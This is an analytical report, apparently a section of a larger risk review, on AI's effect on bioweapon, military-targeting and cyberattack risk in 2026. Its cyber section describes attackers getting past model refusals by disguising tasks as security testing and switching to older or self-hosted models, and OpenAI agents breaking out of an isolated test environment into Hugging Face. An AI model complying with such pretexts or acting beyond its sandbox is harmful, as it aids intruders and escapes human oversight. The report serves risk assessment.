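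The models in this study kept their safeguards, yet 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could serve harmful as well as legitimate purposes. Safeguards in mid-2025 evidently did not stop novices from using commercial models for this kind of work. Some of the information was probably harmless, and developers do not want their models to refuse all biology students.

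### How both results can be true

A written problem requires only the right answer, but in a laboratory someone must also carry it out, often over several days, and notice when something is going wrong. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two studies and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

Mistakes also matter more in a laboratory procedure than in a test, because one wrong choice early on can ruin everything after it. Suppose a procedure has ten steps and a novice gets each one right 90% of the time. The chance of completing it is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. At 95% per step it is 60%, and at 98% it is 82%. A model that answers individual questions well may therefore still leave most people unable to complete the procedure, and a modest further improvement could greatly increase the number who finish.

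A single difficult task can also limit how many people complete all the tasks. Active Site's AI group did noticeably better at growing cells, but only 16% assembled the DNA and 18% produced the virus. Even if AI had taught everyone to grow cells, at most 16% could have completed all three core tasks unless it also helped with the others.

The gap between digital and physical work may not last. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also describes demonstrations in which AI systems planned physical experiments and carried them out with laboratory equipment. If machines do more manual work, a test of what novices can do by hand will become a poorer guide to the risk.

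### Whether novices are the right people to test

A common objection to both studies is that AI might help trained people more than novices. Someone with a biology degree can ask a precise question and recognise a wrong answer, which the novices in the trial struggled to do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* makes this argument about people with only basic university training.

Past attackers also had training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees, and the FBI concluded that a senior American biodefence researcher had posted the anthrax letters of 2001. Trained people would probably learn to use a new model's abilities before novices did, so a trial of novices may reveal the danger late.

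The argument for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. Many experts could already do the work, so AI adds less to what they can do. A model that enabled even a small share of the general public to do it would greatly increase the number of people able to carry out an attack.

A laboratory trial with experts would help settle this. Righetti explains in the METR post that it would be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define in original research, and dangerous work needs stricter oversight. Until someone runs such a trial, Active Site's result is moderately reassuring about beginners but much less so about people who lack only one or two skills.

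### What experts expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports estimates of the chance of an epidemic, which none of these experiments measures. Before the trial, the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change under various assumptions about AI.

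The table below shows the experts' median answers. The last column converts each annual chance into a chance over five years, assuming the annual chance stays the same.

| Assumption | Yearly risk | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus | 1.25% | 6.1% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and on DNA orders | 0.4% | 2.0% |

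AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the yearly risk in this scenario, and the safeguards take away 0.85 of them:

(1.25 − 0.4) ÷ (1.25 − 0.3) = 0.85 ÷ 0.95 = 89%

The median answers imply that the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds, but only about two-thirds of the total risk, because they target the added risk and leave most of the original 0.3% in place.

Saeri and colleagues' panel put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks at 12% over five years, even with mitigation. This estimate covers cyberattacks, every kind of weapon and financial losses of $100 billion, so it is broader than the 2.0% in the table, which is only for epidemics. It is also a mean, which a few very worried experts can pull upwards, while the 2.0% comes from a median.

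Other differences would tend to make the institute's estimate higher than the panel's. On the panel's scale, an epidemic counts as a catastrophe by death toll only if it kills more than a million people, ten times the threshold in the institute's question. The institute's question also covers epidemics in which AI plays no part. The two estimates are therefore compatible, and neither can be used to check the other.

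The institute and SecureBio found that o3 had matched a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test by April 2025. Most of the experts had expected AI to do this only after 2030. The median expert had said that such a performance would raise the yearly risk to 1.5%, five times the baseline.

### Forecasters overestimated the laboratory results

Before they knew Active Site's results, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the median predictions with the outcome in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

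| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters were the most accurate, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The virologists' largest error had little to do with AI, since they expected almost a third of beginners to succeed using the internet alone, perhaps because people who have done a job for years forget how hard it was to learn. Their predictions for beginners with and without AI differed by ten percentage points, not much more than the superforecasters' eight. With only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups are uncertain.

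Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and reconsidered the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change is reasonable, because an outbreak depends on more than the skill of novices, and "human-caused" here includes laboratory accidents.

The forecasters expected 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts are cautious about AI progress and predate the finding that newer models avoid several of the old mistakes. The median forecaster would put the yearly outbreak risk at 0.7% if a repeat found 25% success with AI and 5% without, and at 1.3% if half of participants succeeded.

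The two surveys suggest that forecasters underestimate AI at one stage of the problem and overestimate it at another. They expected AI to take much longer than it did to match virologists on a written test, which would lead them to underestimate the risk. They also expected it to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did, which would lead them to overestimate it.

The surveys also give reason to doubt experts' answers to "what if" questions. In the earlier survey, the median expert said the yearly risk would be 1.5% if AI matched the best virologists on the test. AI reached that level, yet the median in the later survey was still 0.3%, even before anyone had seen the trial's results. The comparison is rough because the later survey had different participants and also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. But it is a reason not to treat the fall from 1.25% to 0.4%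 as a measurement of how much safeguards reduce the risk.

### From a gain in skill to deaths and dollars

Developers who find that a model helps people in the laboratory still have to decide how dangerous that is. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a simple model for this at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. It covers one threat, a lone attacker or very small group that engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. The estimate multiplies six quantities:

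expected deaths per year = people × share able to make the virus × share not stopped × share who try × chance that it spreads × deaths if it does

Righetti estimates each quantity from past cases, comparable events in other fields, interviews and surveys. He then supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates.

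| | Yearly chance of an epidemic, before and after the gain | Expected deaths per year, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% → 1.0% | 2,000 → 14,000 |
| Median reviewer | 0.1% → 0.6% | 2,000 → 8,000 |

Righetti's increase of 12,000 expected deaths a year is equivalent to about $100 billion a year, at roughly $8 million per death. This is an average over many possible years. In about 99 years out of 100 no such epidemic would happen, and in the other year one might kill more than a million people. An expected loss of $100 billion therefore differs from a single $100 billion event on the expert survey's scale.

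Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance after the gain is very wide, from 0.15% to 13%, and its lower end is the same as the central estimate without AI. Someone who thinks almost nobody wants to start an epidemic can enter a smaller number for the share who try, and the result falls in proportion. The model is most useful for finding which inputs people disagree about. It leaves out attacks by states and attacks with agents that do not spread from person to person, such as anthrax.

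The estimates also bear on the dispute over novices and experts. On Righetti's assumptions, most of the added danger comes from people with a general scientific education and little laboratory skill, who are quite similar to the volunteers in Active Site's trial. Righetti assumes that AI would double the share of laboratory biologists with PhDs who could make the virus from 20% to 40%, adding about 30,000 people, and raise the share of science graduates who could do so from 1% to 11%, adding 2 million. Righetti also assumes that a capable PhD biologist is five times as likely to try as a capable science graduate, but the added graduates outnumber the added biologists by much more than five to one.

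That makes the trial a fair but incomplete test of the model's main assumption. The AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the internet group's. At the upper end of the trial's 95% range, it would have been 2.62 times the internet group's, or about 17%, which is almost 11 points higher. Mid-2025 models therefore probably did not provide the ten-point gain that Righetti assumes, especially since influenza is harder to make than the trial's virus, but the trial does not quite rule it out.

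If AI could also help attackers identify viruses that could cause an epidemic, Righetti estimates that expected deaths would rise to 50,000 a year. Neither of the February experiments tested this ability directly, so their results offer little reassurance about it.

### Which of the assumed safeguards exist

The experts who expected risk to fall to 0.4% assumed quite strict measures. Governments would require frontier models to stay closed, and companies would protect them against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering a request it should refuse). Major economies would also make DNA suppliers screen all orders and customers. By December 2026, none of these measures was fully in place.

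| Assumed safeguard | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Frontier models must stay closed | No general requirement; Moonshot and others publish weights |
| Protection against jailbreaks | Leading closed developers have it, largely by their own choice |
| Compulsory screening of DNA orders and customers | A US policy for federally funded buyers, in full force from October 2027; bills to cover everyone are pending |

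OpenAI and Google strengthened their precautions against biological weapons in 2025, for the same reason Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. These protections are probably better than the ones Zhang and colleagues' participants easily got past, but they do not cover open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards.

Screening DNA orders works whichever AI model an attacker uses, because laboratories have to get their DNA from somewhere. Companies make DNA to order for researchers. A supplier that screens orders compares each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks that the customer is legitimate. It can stop an order however good the AI's advice to the buyer was.

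The White House issued a new national policy on such screening on 5 November 2026. As NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy any synthetic DNA, and any machines that print it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders with tools that NIST has verified, check their customers and report suspicious requests. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

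The policy is stronger than the 2024 framework it replaces, under which suppliers largely attested to their own compliance. But it does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a later president can change it. Suppliers that serve both covered and private customers may well screen everyone, since running two systems is inconvenient. Those that serve only private customers have less reason to pay for screening, and they compete on price with companies that do.

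Two bills in Congress could close this gap. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes S. 3741, introduced in January, which would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by all gene synthesis providers. A House bill, H.R. 10197, has a similar aim, and NTI wants Congress to merge the two.

Industry opposition doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to mandatory screening. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter in favour of a legal requirement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and by leaders of American companies that make DNA. Suppliers that already screen would benefit from a law that imposes the same cost on their competitors. AI companies would benefit too, because screening by suppliers makes them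 less reliant on their own safeguards.

An American law would not bind a supplier that sells only abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and argues that foreign suppliers might adopt American standards to keep their American customers. That could spread screening faster than a treaty would, but suppliers with no American business would have no such incentive.

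The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio hopes that by 2030 more than 80% of providers will screen both orders and customers, and 90% will recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Even then, some suppliers would not screen, and an attacker needs only one of them. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

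Governments are also paying for research on defences. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab will use AI to speed up work on medicines and vaccines, and try to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Vaccines could reduce deaths from an epidemic even if every earlier safeguard had failed. They could also do so in epidemics that began naturally or with a laboratory accident.

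## Military weapons: AI targeting in the 2026 war on Iran

Armed forces already use AI to choose targets. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with the help of a software platform called the Maven Smart System. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the total reached 13,000 within a month. On the first day, American missiles also hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed about 120 children.

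### From sensor data to a strike

Armed forces collect far more satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted communications than their analysts can examine. The data analytics company Palantir built Maven to help process this material, under a Pentagon contract worth $1.3 billion. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) describes how the system combines these sources on one screen, classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and draws up strike plans.

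Officers call the path from finding a target to hitting it the "kill chain". Traditionally, intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews each handled a part of it. Maven is now used between the first intelligence and the later reviews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Staff used to take hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, but before the attack on Iran they did much of that work in several minutes.

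Maven also used Claude, Anthropic's language model, though accounts of its role differ. Military Times reports that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude helped identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets. Both accounts could be true, since Claude could have ranked targets it did not create. The Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons (Desmarais, 2026, *AI on the battlefield*).

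Military Times reports that, by the Pentagon's own data, Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60% of the time. That is a serious weakness when deciding whether a shape under a net is a missile launcher. It probably had little to do with Minab, where the building was easy to see and the mistake was about what people used it for.

### What happened in Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh school and its grounds. Counts of the dead range from 156 in O'Connor's article to more than 170 in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

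The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images shows that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, the images showed brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch. The school had its own website. American records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and staff entered it into Maven with the other potential targets.

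The Pentagon began a full investigation in March. Officials told the Los Angeles Times in September that it had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon had not published any findings by 26 November. Most of what the public knows about the cause therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously and could share only part of what they knew.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in Lamerd, where a strike killed 22 people. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding, though prosecutors could eventually use it in international courts.

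### Competing accounts of the cause

Nearly everyone agrees that the intelligence was out of date. One American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which the government used to plan the strike.

Senior officials also reportedly ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence before using it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources described the warnings. If the report is accurate, the failure resulted from the officials' decision to ignore the warnings as well as from a gap between two databases.

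The sharpest disagreement is about AI's role. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was probably not the cause and that ordinary human error was more likely. Former military officials took the same view in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. But officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation later said that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence.

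Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some anomalies. The check was evidently feasible, though that doesn't prove Palantir had a duty to provide it earlier.

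These accounts can be reconciled, because software can work as its maker intended and still contribute to a wrong strike if the people using it believe it performs a check that it does not. Militaries made errors like this long before AI. In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which copies existing procedures can speed up the same error.

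### How much time a reviewer has

The main safeguard against a wrong strike is a human who makes the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that people kept this authority throughout. No available reporting shows an AI system deciding on its own to attack the school in Minab, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The safeguard was therefore in place but did not prevent the strike on the school.

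One possible reason is lack of time. If several teams review targets in parallel, the time available for each target is:

minutes per target = 60 × number of teams ÷ targets per hour

A thousand targets in 24 hours is about 42 an hour, and 13,000 in 30 days is about 18 an hour. The table is based on three assumptions: the teams work around the clock, one team reviews each target once, and every target gets equal time. The numbers of teams are invented, because the Pentagon has not said how many it used.

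| Review teams | At the first day's pace | At the first month's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 166 minutes |

The first-day column understates the review time per target if planners reviewed many of those targets before the war. Spreading the same work over two weeks would allow 14 times as long for each. But adding teams doesn't help at a stage where one person must approve every target. A commander who approved all 1,000 targets during the first day would have had 86 seconds for each, even without sleeping. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators get to review a target is "exceedingly small".

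A faster pace also produces more errors when the quality of review stays the same. Suppose 1% of proposed targets are wrong and reviewers catch nine in ten of those. A list of 1,000 targets would then lead to one wrong strike, and a list of 13,000 to thirteen. Commanders could have used the hours Maven saved to check each target more carefully, but officials told the Los Angeles Times that the administration's order for an overwhelming assault shortened the time for finalising targets.

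More time alone would not have been enough. A reviewer who saw only the old database entry would have approved the Minab site as readily after an hour as after a minute. According to Semafor, people with outdated information had little reason to doubt it unless they compared recent satellite photos with older ones. A useful review needs a second source of information, or a person whose job is to look for civilians.

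Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut about 90% of the staff of several Pentagon teams that worked on preventing civilian harm, leaving fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Their reviews had become routine in recent years but were never compulsory, and it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

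People may also check less carefully when a computer has done the first part of the work. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school that found people using language models spend less and less time examining the results and sometimes rely on an answer they know to be wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". The finding concerns language model users in general, and officers choosing targets have far stronger reasons to be careful. Still, it resembles what investigators say about staff who trusted Maven to catch old data.

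### American rules and international talks

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban these weapons, require a person to approve every strike, or cover planning software. The missiles that hit Minab flew to coordinates that people had approved, so a rule about weapons that choose their own targets would not have stopped them.

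Rules for checking the output of AI systems used by military staff are less developed. Hegseth's *Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy* of January 2026 orders the Pentagon to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading models. Intelligence experts say the government has no single standard for verifying these tools' output, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* quotes a source familiar with military policy as saying there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths.

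Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states, have so far produced no binding treaty on autonomous weapons. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, the members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026).

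About 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Decisions at the UN talks require consensus, so a single member can block them (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the talks ended without a clear mandate to negotiate (ICRC, 2026). It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

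Countries could write a treaty outside the convention, where no country has a veto, and 163 states backed a call for negotiations at the United Nations in October. But it would bind only the countries that joined, and those with the most advanced weapons might stay out.

### How far Minab is from a catastrophe

On Saeri and colleagues' scale, the Minab strike would be severe, one level below catastrophic. The strike killed 156 people, so it would take about 6,400 like it to reach the survey's catastrophic threshold of a million deaths. That is roughly half the number of targets hit in the first month, which was 13,000. If 1% of those targets had been mistakes as deadly as Minab, about 20,000 people would have died, an appalling toll but a fiftieth of the threshold.

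The financial threshold is much easier to reach. The war has effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz to most oil tankers, and a long interruption of that trade could cost the world more than $100 billion. But people decided to start the war and might have started it without Maven, so AI may have added little to that loss.

AI could contribute to a million deaths more directly if an army used very large numbers of weapons that choose and attack targets themselves. Without a person having to approve each strike, the army would be limited mainly by how many weapons it could build and launch, rather than by its staff. Weapons with some autonomy have already raised concerns in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, though the degree of human oversight varies.

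The current performance of automatic targeting suggests that such an attack would be hard to carry out against an army. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that it catches less than half of targets because the enemy camouflages them. Civilians would be less protected because they do not usually hide from drones, and an attacker who wanted to kill indiscriminately would not care about mistakes. Even so, if each drone killed one person half the time, killing a million people would take two million drones, all of which would have to get past any defences. No attack of this kind has come near that scale, so estimates of its likelihood are mostly guesswork.

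Nuclear war would need far fewer weapons, and an incident in 2026 shows how AI might contribute to a crisis between nuclear powers. During the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report, produced with the help of AI, that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

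An analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard report, which other officials treated as ordinary intelligence. Hindustan Times reports that armed personnel were ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely, discovered AI's role and called off the operation.

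One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". This is possible, but sailors would first have had to board the ship, China would have had to respond with force, and both governments would then have had to let the fighting grow until one of them used a nuclear weapon. Nobody has good data on how likely any of these steps was. The story also depends on four anonymous sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used.

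Human review worked in this case, but only at the last moment. The officials had time to ask where the report came from, and they had one ship to consider rather than a thousand targets. In a nuclear crisis, officials might have only minutes. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but a president with that control can still act on a false report.

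## Cyberattacks: software flaws found faster than they are fixed

The panel's 12% for weapons also covers cyberattacks, where attackers and defenders can use the same models. In 2026, AI models found tens of thousands of software flaws. The remaining risk depends largely on whether owners can fix these flaws before attackers use them.

The largest public effort to help the owners is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic (2026) launched on 7 April with partners such as Microsoft, Google, Apple and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic gave the partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had not released because of its hacking ability. In June it invited about 150 more organisations, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026).

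### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

A model reads a program's code and reports a suspected flaw. Someone then has to reproduce the problem, because some reports are false alarms, and judge how serious it is. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company or an outside security firm does this work, checks whether a fix already exists, and writes to the maintainers, the people who look after the software. The maintainers then write a patch, which takes two weeks on average for a serious flaw. By convention, the finder keeps the details secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears, to give users time to install it, because the patch protects them only once it is installed.

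Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Two articles analyse the ledger's figures for 2 November: *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), in Infosecurity Magazine.

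| Step | Who does it | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Find | AI model | 37,966 suspected flaws |
| Verify | Anthropic and security firms | About 6,000 reviewed by hand in early October, out of more than 29,000 |
| Report | Anthropic | 4,866 reported but not marked fixed, 193 waiting to go out |
| Patch | Maintainers | 217 marked fixed |
| Install | Every user of the software | Not in the ledger |

Findings must first wait to be verified, and Anthropic says that it is "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". They then wait for maintainers to fix them, and by May some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Between 8 September and 2 November, the ledger gained 11,813 findings and 15 fixes. At that rate of fixing, the maintainers would need about 49 years to clear the 4,866 reports they already have.

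More flaws have been fixed than the ledger shows. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger, and Anthropic says it misses some patches because maintainers release them without an announcement. Another 1,654 findings were duplicates, often because someone else had found the flaw first and may have fixed it. The ledger also leaves out the flaws that Glasswing's partners found in their own products, which came to at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Companies can usually repair their own code faster because they don't have to wait for a volunteer. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser.

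In October Anthropic tried to shorten the first queue with a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. This shifts the checking to maintainers but doesn't reduce it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings are genuine. Curl may be an unusually hard case, because people have searched its code for years, but a maintainer who has to discard more than half of the reports takes longer to reach the real ones.

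The third queue is of fixes waiting for users to install them. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any previous full year, and credits AI for the volume. In April it had fixed 163, according to ID.nl's *Patch Tuesday oktober 2026* (2026). Companies often test updates before installing them to make sure that a fix does not break other software, and Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) describes the strain that so many fixes put on their staff.

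Some software flaws never get fixed. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) describes the XWEB EVO, a box that controls refrigeration in supermarkets. Its maker stopped issuing fixes in March. After VulnCheck published 14 flaws in the device, someone tried to exploit one within an hour and 40 minutes. Owners can only disconnect the device from the internet or replace it.

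### Why the share exploited has not risen

VulnCheck's count of software flaws recorded in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a second count of 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the growth to AI. *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (Help Net Security, 2026) notes that some of the growth came from two large cataloguers adding old records. The article's June forecast of 66,000 for the whole year was out of date within months.

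Attackers have used only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and VulnCheck reports that this share has stayed steady. Many flaws are hard to use or give an intruder little of value, so twice as many flaws do not necessarily give attackers twice as many ways in. A criminal with a method that already works also has no reason to develop a hundred more. Owners find many of the flaws themselves and fix them before anyone else knows. *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that Google's own staff had found 401 of the 433 flaws fixed in one update to its Chrome browser.

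Flaws found with AI don't seem to be more dangerous than others. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%. So the number of recorded flaws is a poor measure of danger, and a rise is partly good news because a flaw has to be found before anyone can fix it.

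Even if the share of flaws that are exploited stays at 1.4%, the number exploited doubles when the total doubles. VulnCheck added 1,363 flaws to its list of exploited ones between January and mid-November 2026, compared with 884 found in all of 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026). It listed nearly 500 in the first half of 2026, or about 80 a month, and more than 860 in the next four and a half months, or about 190 a month. Some may be old flaws that VulnCheck has only now catalogued, but the most reassuring studies of exploitation cover the first half of the year and may already be out of date.

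The percentage of registered flaws that are exploited is also unreliable. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited flaws, avoids calculating it because more organisations may now register flaws, which would raise the number registered but not the number exploited. The percentage does not measure damage either, since one flaw in widely used software can do more damage than a thousand flaws in programs that hardly anyone runs.

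### What attackers have done with AI

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes the first well-documented case of AI running most of an espionage campaign. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. The attackers split the work into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it was testing defences for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. Claude also made things up, such as passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

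By the autumn of 2026, criminals were doing similar things for very little money. TechRadar's *Massive Chinese hack uses AI agents to steal over 600,000 credit cards* (2026) reports findings by the security company Gambit, and Mediafax's *Un hacker a spart peste 100 de site-uri folosind inteligența artificială* relays a Reuters investigation of a separate campaign. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* describes a third operation, which the security company Acronis exposed. Google found a fourth on a server the operator had left open to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026).

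| Attacker | Scale | Known damage |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese card thieves (Gambit) | 27 organisations breached in five days in September | At least 600,000 payment records stolen since July |
| Chinese-speaking hacker (Reuters) | Over 1,200 websites attacked from 25 September, over 100 breached | Theft of data not established |
| One Taiwanese operator (Acronis) | Hundreds of organisations targeted in 11 countries | Medical records from emergency services, data from universities |
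| Operator writing in Russian (Google) | Mainly French media, entertainment and education sites | Data stolen, amount unknown |

The low cost of these attacks matters as much as their size. The card thieves spent about $25 on each target. The hacker in the Reuters case sent instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters, and the agents then worked for about 23 hours on each successful break-in, which cost roughly $50. A skilled person would charge far more for that many hours. At these prices, attackers can afford to try small companies that were not worth the time before.

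Google's case shows how patches can help attackers. The operator's system compared popular web applications before and after an update, identified the flaw the update had fixed, then wrote and launched an exploit, with no person involved. Attackers have long studied patches this way, but it used to take skill and time. OKDIARIO's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* (2026) describes another example from Google's report, involving two flaws in the printing software PaperCut. Researchers had working AI-written exploits within a day. Four days later someone, probably also using AI, was attacking hundreds of organisations.

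Safeguards hindered the attackers but did not stop them. The card thieves used an older Claude model after newer ones had refused. The commercial models used by the Taiwanese operator helped build the system but repeatedly refused to attack anyone, so the operator turned to weaker models running on rented hardware. Models that attackers can run themselves are improving. Anyone can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which solves 81% of the problems on its developer's hacking test. Attackers also steal access to good models. Google's incident responders handled cases in which intruders ran up AI bills of up to $1 million on a victim's account.

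AI agents can also cause security breaches by accident. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had switched off the agents' usual safeguards for a security test and expected them to stay inside an isolated environment. Business Standard reports that the break-in took hours and would probably have taken a person weeks.

These attacks are serious crimes, but none is close to a catastrophe. If each of the 600,000 stolen payment records led to $200 of fraud, which is a high guess, the loss would be $120 million. It would take more than 800 such thefts to reach $100 billion. The tools also work quickly rather than stealthily, so they leave traces that make them easier to catch. Nicholas Butts, who works on security policy at Microsoft, says in NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* that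 state hackers experimenting with AI are "still far away from the best humans".

### Who gains, and when

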